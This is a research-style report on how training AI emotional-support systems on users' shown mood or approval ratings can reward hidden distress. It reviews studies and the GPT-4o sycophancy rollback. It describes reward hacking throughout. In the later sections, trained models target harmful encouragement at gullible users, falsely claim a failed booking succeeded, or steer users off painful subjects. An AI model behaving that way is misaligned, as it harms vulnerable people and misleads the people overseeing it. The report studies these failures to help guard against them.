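# Feedback for AI emotional support when users hide their distress

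## How can feedback reward a support system for hidden distress?

Emotional support is now an ordinary use of AI chatbots. People bring break-ups, panic, loneliness and trouble at work to counselling apps and general assistants. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) puts conversations driven by emotional or psychological needs at 2.9% of the traffic on the company's assistant, Claude, most of them about coaching and relationship advice. Developers improve such systems partly through feedback, collecting signs that a reply went well and adjusting the system to produce more replies like it. For emotional support, the obvious sign is that the user seems to feel better, but a score based on that sign will be the same if the user is only hiding their distress.

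Felt distress is the suffering a person experiences, whether or not anyone else can tell. Shown distress is the part of that suffering visible in words, ratings or behaviour. Masked distress is felt distress that a person hides, plays down or stops mentioning. Psychologists have long studied a narrower version called expressive suppression, which *Regulation of positive and negative emotion*, a 2013 article, defines as holding back the expression of an emotion so that an observer would not know about it. Masking in a chat can take less effort, because the user only has to drop the subject.

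### What training does with a good score

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. It gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them, and then updates the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Training shifts the system's policy, which is its learned way of choosing what to say, in small steps towards whatever raises a number called the reward signal.

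Developers can't feed a person's actual feelings into that procedure, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for those feelings. Examples include a thumbs-up, a mood rating at the end of a chat, and a program's estimate of how cheerful the last few messages sound. A proxy can track the real target quite well until training starts to optimise it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the problem, defines a "proxy gap" for any single output as its true value minus its proxy score. For a support system, the change over training matters more, so the Goodhart gap here means the improvement on the proxy minus the improvement in the real target, once training is optimising the proxy. Such gaps occur in practice. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking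 in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling model whose reward score kept climbing while its score on an outside benchmark fell from 3.69 to 3.37.

In an imagined exchange, a user writes that she has cried every night since her sister died. The system replies that grief takes time and that she is clearly a strong person, then asks about her plans for the weekend. She answers that she's fine, thanks, and they talk about the weekend. A program that compares the tone of her first and last messages gives the conversation a high score because it starts with sadness and ends with small talk. Training then makes that kind of reply slightly more likely the next time someone mentions something painful. If the system had asked what the nights are like, she might have stayed on the subject, her last messages would have been sadder,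 and training would have made the more attentive reply less likely. Over many thousands of conversations, the policy drifts towards quick reassurance and changes of subject.

The drift can occur without anyone intending to deceive. The developer wanted users to feel better, the user was perhaps only being polite, and the policy does not need a concept of hiding. Wang and colleagues describe the underlying mechanism as compression, in which a reward score maps many different situations onto one number. If one woman says "I'm fine" because she feels comforted and another says it because she has given up on the conversation, both conversations get the same score, so training does not favor the reply that produced the comfort.

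Something similar happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside several other changes that each looked beneficial alone. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreeableness). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, though a few expert testers said it felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway and began reversing the update three days later. Nobody measured masked distress, so the episode isn't evidence that users hid anything, but it shows that a well-meant signal of user approval can make a widely used model worse while the usual checks look fine. In *On Targeted Manipulation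 and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced much worse behaviour with simulated users.

### A model of the hidden share

A line of arithmetic makes the problem easier to see. Let F be felt distress on a scale from 0 to 10, and let h be the share of it that the person hides, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). Shown distress S is then

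S = F × (1 − h)

Suppose the developer rewards the system for each point that S falls. Felt distress stays at 8 while the hidden share rises from 0.25 to 0.75. Shown distress then falls by two thirds, from 8 × 0.75 = 6 to 8 × 0.25 = 2. The system is rewarded for a four-point improvement although the person feels as bad as before, so the Goodhart gap is 4.

The other combinations below all start from the same person, who has a felt distress of 8 and hides a quarter of it.

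| What changes | Felt distress at the end | Share hidden at the end | Shown distress at the end | Gain on the proxy | Real gain | Goodhart gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The person only hides more | 8 | 0.75 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| The person feels worse and hides more | 9 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 3.75 | −1 | 4.75 |
| Distress halves, openness stays the same | 4 | 0.25 | 3 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| The person feels somewhat better and opens up fully | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

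The system earns a smaller reward for halving someone's suffering than for getting them to hide more of it. The last row is arguably worse for a developer, because the system earns nothing for what many people would call good support: the user feels better and has stopped hiding anything. If the person had started out hiding half their distress, shown distress would have risen from 4 to 6, and the conversation would have counted as a failure.

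By the same formula, one point of real relief lowers shown distress by 0.75 for the person at the start, while hiding another tenth of their distress lowers it by 0.8. Once three quarters is hidden, a point of real relief lowers shown distress by only 0.25, while hiding another tenth still lowers it by 0.8. So the more people already hide, the smaller the reward for actually helping them. The reward for hiding is proportional to F, so it is largest for the people who feel worst. Whether training increases hiding depends on which change is easier to bring about. Steering someone off a subject takes one message, while relieving grief usually takes much longer, so it is reasonable to worry that training will favour hiding.

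The model assumes that hiding distress leaves it roughly unchanged. Laboratory work mostly supports this. *Psychological Resilience*, a review of research on how people regulate their emotions, cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which suppression had a large effect on what people expressed and no consistent effect on the negative emotion they felt. This roughly matches the first row of the table. But the experiments concern faces, voices and bodies, so applying the result to a typed "I'm fine" is an extrapolation. The hidden share, h, is a conceptual tool. Nobody has a value of h for the users of any support system, and in real people it will change with the topic and the time of day.

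### The people who leave

Scores can also improve when every user answers honestly, if people who get worse stop using the system. For example, a support system might have ten users, five with felt distress of 4 and five with felt distress of 8, for an average of 6. A month later, four of the people at 8 have risen to 9 and stopped using the system. The other six feel the same as before, so the average among remaining users is (5 × 4 + 8) / 6, or about 4.7. The developer's chart shows a fall of 1.3 points, even though average distress across all ten people has risen to 6.4.

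A reward averaged over the people who are still there does not fall when a reply drives an unhappy person away. When a developer tests two versions side by side and keeps the one with the better average rating, that version may have scored higher only because it lost more of its unhappiest users. Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when whether a value is missing depends on the value itself, as when people stop answering because they feel worse.

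Chatbot companies publish little about the users they lose, but online therapy has good records. Karin, Crane and colleagues (2021), in *Predictors, Outcomes, and Statistical Solutions of Missing Cases in Web-Based Psychotherapy*, studied 6,701 patients who started an eight-week course at an Australian online clinic. At the end, 36% did not fill in the questionnaire. That share was 95% among patients who completed only one of the five lessons and about 10% among those who completed all five. If the missing patients had done as well as the others, their average depression score would have been 6.3 on a scale that runs to 27. Adjusting for how severe their symptoms were at the start and how much of the course they completed raised that estimate to 8.8, which raises the average for the whole group from 6.3 to roughly 7.2.

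The missing patients had started at about 13, so even the more pessimistic estimate has them improving, though less than the rest. That is still an estimate, but an earlier study was able to check such estimates against patients' real answers. *Wish You Were Here* (Karin, Dear and colleagues, 2018) had 138 missing patients out of 820, and the clinic reached 55 of them three months later. Statistical methods that ignored lesson completion and initial severity missed those patients' actual scores by between −32% and 70%, while methods that used both came within 8%. This is encouraging for clinics, which have both pieces of information for everyone who enrols. A chatbot developer usually has neither a symptom questionnaire nor a course record for someone who closes the window after a bad evening, and so has much less information for correcting its estimates.

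### When the relief is real

A falling distress score can reflect real improvement, since a user who says she is fine often is, or is at least better than she was. *Psychological Resilience* reports that distraction consistently reduces negative feeling in laboratory studies, in people with and without clinical conditions, and that reappraisal, which means finding another way to see a situation, does too. A system can distract a user by changing the subject or help her reappraise by suggesting a kinder reading of events, and either can bring real relief. A developer who treated every drop in shown distress as masking would penalise a lot of good support.

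However, the relief from distraction tends not to last. In several experiments, the benefit disappeared or reversed over time, and people who encountered the upsetting material again after distracting themselves reacted more strongly to it. A score taken at the end of the conversation would record the relief but not any distress that returns later. OpenAI described a similar problem with its April update in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, writing that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

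Reducing distress also differs from removing its cause. Someone who dreads opening letters about a debt may feel much better after a conversation that presents debt as common and survivable, but they still have the debt. Studies in the same review link reappraisal to better outcomes when people cannot change their situation, and to no benefit or even harm when they can, perhaps because feeling better weakens the motive to act. Practical help is not always right either. A bereavement cannot be fixed, and some studies associate attempts to change an uncontrollable situation with worse adjustment. Even if training used a perfect measure of felt distress, it would miss whether the cause could be changed and whether it had been. The conversation about debt would count as a success even if the letters stayed unopened, at least until the unpaid debt caused new distress.

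### No gauge for felt distress

No system can read a user's emotional state perfectly, and text, the signal most readily available to a chatbot, is a weak one. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 viewpoint article written largely by clinicians, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript, because two users can write similar things in very different states and the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion* (Munin, Ong and colleagues, 2025) compared the emotional words people used with how they said they felt. The two matched fairly well when people told short stories aloud about good and bad events in their lives, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.64 (1 would be a perfect match, 0 none). In half-hour conversations between strangers, which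 are closer to a chat, the researchers found no consistent relationship.

Newer language models detect emotions better than word counts do, but their accuracy is still limited. *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life* (Koch, Harari and colleagues, 2026) applied such models to 12,285 short recordings in which 934 people described their situation, thoughts and feelings. The predictions correlated with self-reported contentment at 0.37 and with self-reported sadness at only 0.24. The researchers suggest that sadness may show in subtle cues or in silence.

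A change in tone reveals little about whether a user feels better. Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations compared each user's first three messages with the last three and found that their language typically became slightly more positive. Relief would produce that pattern, but so would hiding distress. A footnote adds that people may describe the problem first, which sounds negative, and then discuss it in more neutral language. Anthropic says it measured expressed language, "not emotional states".

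Facial expressions are an unreliable guide to what someone feels. People smile more often when happy than when not, but *Faking It Isn't Making It*, a 2025 review, describes the relationship between felt emotion and facial expression as weak and variable. Bodily signals such as skin conductance are also unreliable, since people feeling the same emotion can have quite different physical reactions. For that reason, *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures* (2023) gives priority to asking people how they feel, but warns that their answers may also be biased. Asking can also change the emotional response being measured. In *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, Kassam and Mendes (2013) gave people a maths task designed to make them angry or ashamed. Angry participants who had to report their feelings showed a different cardiovascular response from those who did not, but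 reporting made no significant difference among ashamed participants.

So Koch and colleagues could only test speech against self-report, and a user who masks distress can also mask it in a questionnaire. Every replacement for the end-of-chat score is also a proxy, whether it is a clinician's rating, a friend's impression or a question sent to the user's phone days later. But some proxies are harder than others for a system's replies to shift without changing how the person feels, and a replacement should be chosen on that basis.

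## From whom do people hide distress, and when?

A second source of feedback helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. If a user hides the same thing from a chatbot, her doctor and a questionnaire, all three assessments will agree but be wrong. If she hides distress only from listeners who might act on it, she may answer more accurately when the listener can't act.

The share of distress a person hides can differ from listener to listener. Suppose a patient's felt distress is 8, and she hides three quarters of it from her doctor but only one quarter on an anonymous form. The doctor sees 8 × 0.25 = 2, and the form records 8 × 0.75 = 6. Unless she exaggerated on the form, she hid at least 4 points from the doctor. A researcher comparing the two can't detect the other 2 points, which she hid from both. Most research on concealment has this limitation, because researchers can usually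 detect hiding only when two sources disagree.

### Answers that go on a record

When US soldiers return from a deployment, the military asks about their mental health on a form that becomes part of their health record. Soldiers may fear losing a posting or a security clearance if they screen positive. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2011 study in which Warner and colleagues also gave soldiers from one brigade an anonymous survey. Of the 3,502 soldiers who went through the official screening, 1,712 completed the survey. Reports of mental health problems were two to four times as common on the survey as on the official form. About a fifth of those who screened positive for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) said they were uncomfortable answering the official form honestly. But as Lucas and colleagues point out, the study compared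 group averages, not each soldier's two answers, so part of the gap may reflect who volunteered for the survey.

Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012) dealt with that problem in a British study, *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, by alternately handing out two versions of a questionnaire to military personnel in Iraq. They gave 315 people an anonymous version and 296 a version that asked for contact details. The anonymous group reported more PTSD, but the groups did not differ significantly on common mental disorders, the category that includes most depression and anxiety. So anonymity seems to matter, though less consistently than the American figures suggest.

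Neither study shows whether two listeners miss distress in the same people. Testing that requires each person to answer twice under their own name. In *Who are the patients who deny suicidal intent?*, Bloch-Elkouby, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues (2023) report such data for 780 psychiatric outpatients in New York. A clinician interviewed each patient about suicidal intent, and a research assistant asked again up to two weeks later.

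| | Told the research assistant | Did not tell the research assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Told the clinician | 16 | 44 |
| Did not tell the clinician | 81 | 639 |

Of the 141 patients who disclosed intent to anyone, only 16 told both the clinician and the research assistant. If the two answers had been unrelated, about 7 would have told both by chance. Another 81 told only the research assistant and 44 told only the clinician, so neither source could replace the other. Those who told only the research assistant were more depressed on average than those who told only the clinician (1.37 against 1.01 on a scale from 0 to 3), so a developer relying on the clinicians' answers would have missed the group that was doing worse.

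The 81 patients may not all have hidden something. Intent can change in two weeks, clinicians and research assistants recorded it with different questions, and most of the clinicians were trainees. The research assistants always interviewed patients second, when patients may have been more at ease. They also had some power, since they had told patients they would alert the clinician to any imminent risk, but Bloch-Elkouby and colleagues think patients may still have seen them as far removed from treatment decisions.

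### What people keep from therapists

Many therapy clients play down their distress, even though they have usually gone to some trouble to find someone to talk to about it. Blanchard and Farber asked 547 clients whether they had ever lied to their therapist about any of 58 topics. According to Refinery29's *We're Lying & Keeping Secrets From Our Therapists*, 93% had lied about at least one of them. The most common lie, told by 54%, was about how bad they felt.

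In the same research, 31% reported dishonesty about suicidal thoughts. Bloch-Elkouby and colleagues report that 70% of those who explained why they hid these thoughts gave fear of hospitalisation as a reason. Farber told Time that people with addictions sometimes keep quiet because they don't want to stop. These findings depend on clients remembering their lies and admitting them to a researcher, so they miss anyone who hid the same thing again in the survey.

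Many people with suicidal thoughts never raise the subject with a professional, perhaps because they never see one, but answer fairly honestly if one asks. *Suicide risk communication and intervention preferences for veterans and service members* cites an earlier survey in which 73% of people with a history of suicidal thoughts had told friends, 48% a mental health professional and 16% a crisis line. In *Are you having thoughts of suicide?*, Hom, Stanley and colleagues asked 306 students with such a history how accurately they had answered when different people asked about it. The students rated their answers to mental health professionals as the most accurate.

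People can also hide distress from someone at first and tell that same person later. In *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation*, a 2025 study of clinicians who treat military clients, one social worker described learning a couple of weeks into treatment that clients had been having suicidal thoughts for some time and had been afraid to say so. If distress were measured only by what clients showed, they would seem to have got worse when they disclosed these thoughts.

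### What a denial can and can't tell

The most cited evidence on denial of suicidal thoughts comes from hospital records. *Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide* (Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs, 2003) reviewed the charts of 76 patients who died by suicide in hospital or shortly after discharge. The charts of 50 patients recorded what they had last said about suicidal thoughts, and 78% of those 50 had denied having any. But staff notes from the final week recorded severe anxiety or agitation in 79% of all 76 patients.

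These figures show that a denial is weak reassurance, but they don't show that denial predicts suicide, because Busch and colleagues had no comparison group of patients who survived. Most patients who deny suicidal thoughts may well be telling the truth. The figures also don't show how many of the patients were hiding something. The symptoms recorded in the charts fluctuated a lot, so some patients may have answered honestly and felt worse later.

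The difficulty is even plainer in a study of 128 people who survived self-inflicted gunshot wounds (Psychiatric News, 2018). About 29% denied attempting suicide. Psychiatric staff found the circumstances suspicious in 16 of those cases, sometimes because a witness contradicted the patient or the patient's own accounts conflicted. The other 21 or so might have had accidents, or might have hidden an attempt that nobody saw. Those who denied an attempt were over ten times more likely to go home than to inpatient care. A hospital that judged its work by what patients said would have counted all of them as lower risk.

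### Telling a computer

If people keep quiet because they fear a listener's judgement, they would be expected to tell a computer more, at least while they believe no human is listening. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that separated this belief from the technology itself. Every participant talked to the same animated interviewer on a screen. The researchers told some participants that software controlled it and others that a person in another room did. Whatever they were told, some got an automated version and others got one that a hidden person operated.

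Participants who believed they were talking to software reported less fear of being judged (an average score of 16.5 against 18.6) and made less effort to present themselves well (56.3 against 59.8). Whether a person or software actually operated the interviewer made no significant difference to either score. The final comparison covered at most 154 of the 239 recruits, partly because the researchers excluded people who did not believe what they had been told. The scores measure how people felt about disclosing rather than what they disclosed. However, Lucas and colleagues cite another of their 2014 experiments, in which people who thought the interviewer was automated revealed more personal details.

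The later work by Lucas and colleagues compared how many PTSD symptoms people reported on forms and to the animated interviewer. In the first study, 24 National Guard members who had returned from Afghanistan answered three questions about symptoms. They reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official form, 0.33 on an anonymous one and 0.79 to the interviewer. In the second study, 126 soldiers and veterans reported an average of 1.05 symptoms on the anonymous form and 1.21 to the interviewer, a difference just short of statistical significance. Nearly all of the difference came from people with low scores on a separate PTSD questionnaire, who averaged 0.17 symptoms on the form and 0.53 to the interviewer. The average barely changed among people with high scores.

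Lucas and colleagues suggest that the interviewer may detect people who conceal symptoms on questionnaires. Extra symptoms reported in the interview could also reflect a lower threshold for what counts as a symptom. The interviewer asked people to talk about any bad dreams or jumpy moments, and coders then classified their stories as yes or no, so someone with mild symptoms might mention a bad dream that they wouldn't think worth ticking on a form. The interview also always followed the anonymous form, which gave people time to remember more.

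In other experiments, however, participants who each talked to a person, a humanoid robot and a voice assistant disclosed more to the person overall. The advantage of computers may depend on the topic, since earlier research that Lucas and colleagues cite found it strongest for illegal or stigmatised behaviour.

### Chatbots and the crisis message

Newer surveys suggest that people tell chatbots things they withhold from other people. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support. Asked why they had turned to AI instead of a person, 62% said they did not want to burden or worry anyone, 53% feared judgement or misunderstanding, and 21% feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant worried that a hospital admission would leave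 nobody to look after a husband with Alzheimer's. Of those surveyed, 71% were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, so many confided in a chatbot even though they had a clinician to talk to.

Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, heard similar reasons from 53 people who had used AI during a mental health crisis. Both surveys recruited adults who had already turned to AI, so they don't show how common this preference is or what teenagers tell a chatbot but not a parent. However, *Characterizing Silence* (2025) cites earlier research in which 22% of adolescents with suicidal thoughts had told nobody.

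However, users may also want to avoid a chatbot's response. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) describes simulated conversations that opened with suicidal statements, ranging from a wish never to wake up to a plan to die that day. If the chatbot did not refer the simulated user to outside help after the first statement, the user sent others of the same severity, and the chatbot eventually made a referral in every conversation. A real user could learn from a few such exchanges which words trigger the crisis message.

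The people with the most to disclose seem the least keen on being given crisis resources or handed off to a human. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six possible replies to a suicidal disclosure, then calculated how strongly each person favoured these options over continued conversation. The average was +1.30 for people without suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 for those with them, and +0.07, which is close to indifference, for those with at least two markers of risk. Among participants whose chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support, 98% thought it should do so.

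Some users plausibly write "I'm exhausted" when they mean something worse, but how many do is unknown. Varadarajan and colleagues did not measure softened wording, and the simulated users followed a script. If users soften their words after a crisis message, they will appear to be improving in the chat log.

### Letting people decline to answer

Someone who wants to keep suicidal thoughts private has little choice but to answer "no" to a yes-or-no question about them, and that answer looks the same as one from somebody who has no such thoughts. *Allowing for Nondisclosure in High Suicide Risk Groups* (Podlogar and Joiner, 2020) tested a third option, "prefer not to disclose", with 135 service members and veterans, 187 men over 50 and 140 LGBTQ young adults.

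Letting participants decline to answer hardly changed how well the questions separated people at risk from others, but many of the higher-risk participants declined. Declining was associated with unhelpful reactions to past disclosures and with wanting to avoid stigmatised consequences.

For example, suppose 20 of 100 users are in serious distress, and 10 of them admit it while the other 10 say no. The developer sees 90 people who say they are fine and can't tell which 10 are not. Now suppose the developer adds the third option, declining to answer, and 6 of the 10 hidden cases choose it, along with 4 of the 80 people who are fine. The developer still sees 10 people who admit distress, but now also sees 10 who decline to answer, 6 of whom are in serious distress. Of the 80 who still say no, 4 are hiding distress, compared with 10 of the 90 before.

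It is less obvious how to score a refusal. Counting it as "no distress" again rewards the system when users hide distress, and leaving it out produces data that are missing not at random. Counting it as distress would penalise the system whenever a user wanted privacy, and training might then favour replies that nudge people back towards "no". The option's usefulness also depends on what happens when someone chooses it. Podlogar and Joiner see it as a way to start a conversation about what makes disclosure difficult. If choosing it automatically triggered a call from a crisis team, someone who feared that call would have good reason to answer "no" instead.

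## What happens when a system is trained on the emotion users show?

Several research teams have trained chatbots to improve a user's mood, usually with another language model playing the user. Simulation lets them run thousands of conversations without exposing anyone in distress to a half-trained system. But whoever designs the simulated user also decides how closely its words match the feelings it is assigned, and the words of people who mask distress don't reliably match their feelings.

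### A simulated user with a readable mood

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese technology company Tencent trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 500 simulated scenarios. In each one, a second model plays a person with a biography, a problem and a hidden intention, such as getting useful advice or hearing that they were not at fault. After every reply, this simulator writes out what the reply was meant to do, whether it suits the hidden intention and how the character would react. It then raises or lowers an emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points and writes the character's next message to match. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

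Training raised the model's average score on a benchmark of new scenarios from 13.3 to 79.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, scored 82.4. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. By default, the same simulator model produced both the training reward and the benchmark score.

That score is the simulator's own record of the character's mood, and developers have no such record for real users. The researchers also instruct the simulator to write more negatively when the score is low, so the character's words roughly follow the score. A reply that got the character to say "I'm fine" without raising the score would earn nothing extra. Training therefore had little opportunity to reward masking, so RLVER's success doesn't show whether the same method would be safe with people who can hide how they feel.

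The word "emotion" is also misleading here, because the simulator's instructions define the score as a mixture of mood and participation, meaning how much the character enjoys and engages with the conversation. A bereaved character could enjoy a conversation, finish with a score of 100 and still dread the night. Wang, Ma and colleagues note that the score correlates strongly with a questionnaire about therapeutic relationships and with ratings of empathy, but those measures also describe the conversation more than the person's distress.

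In a comparison closer to masking, the researchers built a second simulator that was harder to please and was not allowed to reveal its hidden intention. Another model rated it as expressing 63.6% of its emotions and needs, compared with 78.6% for the original. A model trained with these reserved users scored 66.4 on the benchmark, compared with 79.2 for one trained with the original simulator. Without a step in which the model writes out its reasoning before replying, the scores were 19.8 and 61.7. Even when tested with reserved users, the model trained on them scored only 44.7, while the one trained on more open users scored 59.6.

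The researchers suggest that guarded users give a model too little to learn from. Some of the damage may instead have come from the new simulator being harder to please, since it responded well to only 33.1% of replies, compared with 52.4% for the earlier one. Either way, the reward still came from the internal score, so it fully counted unhappiness that a reserved character hid. A developer working with real reserved people would get the same uninformative messages but wouldn't have that score.

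During training, the models began to praise users more and to respond more often to feelings users had only implied, while advice stayed rare. Wang, Ma and colleagues interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, which may be right for many users. But the scenarios also favoured approval, since 66 of the 500 characters wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong and another 57 wanted praise. Models trained without the reasoning step tended to settle on stock lines such as "I'm here for you", yet the better of these two models still scored 68.3.

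In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) later tested RLVER with three newer or different models as scorers. They used the original benchmark and two others: EQBench3, which tests emotional intelligence through role-play and analysis, and EMPA, which tests whether empathy suits the particular person.

| Model doing the scoring | Original benchmark, before and after training | EQBench3, before and after | EMPA, before and after |
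| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 → 46.5 | 42.5 → 44.2 | 15.4 → 26.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 → 53.1 | 43.4 → 44.0 | 16.0 → 14.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.9 → 65.0 | 32.1 → 32.0 | 23.0 → 19.2 |

The gain on the original benchmark is large whichever model does the scoring, but most of it disappears on the other two benchmarks. Huang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses. Still, we would expect this pattern if the trained model had partly learned what one kind of simulated user likes. The table doesn't measure anyone's feelings, so we can't use it to detect a Goodhart gap in felt distress.

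### Rewarding every turn

RLVER's reward depends on how the conversation ends, which makes it hard to tell which replies helped. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, deal with this by also scoring each turn. Their simulator tracks two numbers from 0 to 100: the user's negative emotion, and the relationship, which reflects how far the user trusts the model and wants to engage with it. The reward for a turn is

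r = ½ × (fall in negative emotion ÷ 100) + ½ × (gain in relationship ÷ 100)

If the negative emotion score falls from 80 to 74 and the relationship score rises from 20 to 24, the turn's reward is ½ × 0.06 + ½ × 0.04 = 0.05. A separate final reward compares the end of the conversation with a realistic success, worth +1, and a clear failure, worth −1. Before combining the turn and final rewards, the researchers subtract the conversation's average turn reward from each turn's reward. The turn rewards then only shift credit between replies, and the conversation's overall score depends only on the final reward.

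With this method, the small open model Qwen3-8B went from −22.4 to +22.4, on a scale where zero means the simulated user ended up where they started. With only the final reward and no turn rewards, it reached just −4.9. The difference was larger in scenes where the user needs comfort, such as one in which a woman can't bring herself to tell her family she has lost her job. In these scenes, the full method scored +43.5 and the version without turn rewards scored −6.2. Developers therefore have a practical reason to want immediate emotional feedback, even though a quick change of subject can most easily improve that kind of feedback.

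Half of the score comes from the relationship, so a conversation can earn a positive reward if the user trusts the system more, even if she stays just as upset. Trust could help her open up later, but the formula has no term for openness, and a painful disclosure that made her sound more upset would lower the score of the reply that prompted it.

The trained model learned to do more than give in to people. In one scenario, a customer demands a refund 35 days after a purchase, though the limit is 14 days. The original model repeated the rule until the customer was angrier than at the start. The trained model asked what had gone wrong, then promised to log a fix and apply a credit, and the customer calmed down. Zhu and colleagues consider this offer consistent with the policy, but the conversation ended there, so the model's score didn't depend on whether the promise was kept.

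The gains shrank somewhat when a different model played the user. Qwen3-8B then improved from −23.7 to +16.6, with one of the largest drops in the comfort scenes, perhaps because the two simulators weigh warmth differently. In another test, 42 people played the user from a written profile, talked to two models at once and chose the better one. Over 4,416 comparisons, their ranking of the models agreed fairly well with the main simulator's (rank correlation 0.82). But they compared 15 existing models, not the newly trained ones, and a person playing a laid-off worker isn't hiding distress about a real job loss.

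Neither RLVER nor EIBench tested its trained model on people in distress or checked how anyone felt after the conversation. Neither study ran what seems like the obvious simulation either, which would score the simulated user's felt and shown distress separately, reward the system based only on shown distress, and track what happens to felt distress. Even that would only show what a system can learn from a given simulated user, and simulated clients are often more cooperative than real ones.

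A related system does take its reward from displayed emotion. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for practical tasks, scoring the emotion in a simulated user's next message as +1, 0 or −1. The score rises when a dissatisfied user turns neutral, whether she is content or has given up complaining. But the researchers also rewarded the assistant for completing the task, which limits how much it can gain when a user gives up. In emotional support, there is no equally clear way to tell whether the task is done.

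### Training on users' approval

In the main experiment on exploitable feedback, Williams and colleagues trained models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In their therapy setting, a user describes a temptation, such as using drugs again, and the model replies once. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model that almost always gave acceptable answers. When the simulated users rewarded encouragement, the model began supporting drug use, theft and violence within a few rounds of training.

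Not all real therapy users would reward a chatbot for encouraging harmful plans, so the researchers also made most of the simulated users independent-minded and only a minority "gameable". The gameable users' background text implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else sound advice. It could still identify them when the text did not describe them as gullible.

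Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has about a 13% chance of seeing none of the harmful ones. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model also scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Its written reasoning was little help in detecting the problem, because the model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

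The researchers then tried to fix the training. Adding ordinary safety examples had little effect on the therapy model, even when they made up to 75% of the data. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but it led to subtler manipulation in a travel-booking setting where the booking tool fails and the user can't see the failure. The assistant trained without a filter learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, while the one trained with a filter learned to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

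The booking result looks more like masking than the therapy result does. An assistant that talks someone out of a request avoids a bad rating without solving the problem. A support system might do the same by steering a grieving user towards her weekend plans. But the booking setting did not involve emotions, and in the therapy setting the model gave only one reply before it was rated, so the user had no chance to stop mentioning their distress. Williams and colleagues showed that training can reward harmful validation and target it at vulnerable people, but not that it makes people hide distress.

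They also wrote the gameable users' behaviour themselves, so the experiment shows what training does with such ratings but not how many people give them. They did not test real users, citing the cost and the ethical problems. A study by Wen and colleagues from the same period used real people as evaluators and found that training on human feedback can teach models to convince them of wrong answers. However, those evaluators were judging answers to factual and coding questions, which did not involve their own feelings.

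### Ratings and tone in real conversations

Later evidence from companies shows how real users respond, but without the controls of an experiment. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 reached a service with 500 million weekly users. OpenAI said the model became ["overly supportive but disingenuous"]. The company had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as part of the training reward. It also looked at them in its A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group of users before launch. A model that had learned to attract approval would therefore tend to pass such a test.

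A held-out measure, which developers use only to check the result and not for training, might have revealed the problem. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy at the time, and the closest it had to an independent check was the expert testers who sensed something wrong. The company has since said that it will hold back a launch based on such impressions even if the A/B tests look good. It remains unclear how much harm the clicks did by themselves, because the same update changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment.

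Newer data from Anthropic supports the idea that people approve of some conversations that may be bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will distort the user's picture of reality, lead them to value judgements that are not authentically their own, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were much more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle.

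Conversations with more of this potential received higher approval ratings, which Sharma and colleagues describe as a possible tension between what users like in the short term and what empowers them in the long term. According to The Decoder, the pattern reversed in some cases. The finding is also only a correlation. Conversations about a painful relationship may attract both more thumbs-up clicks and more risky advice, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Still, this finding is the closest real-world counterpart to the gameable ratings that Williams and colleagues invented.

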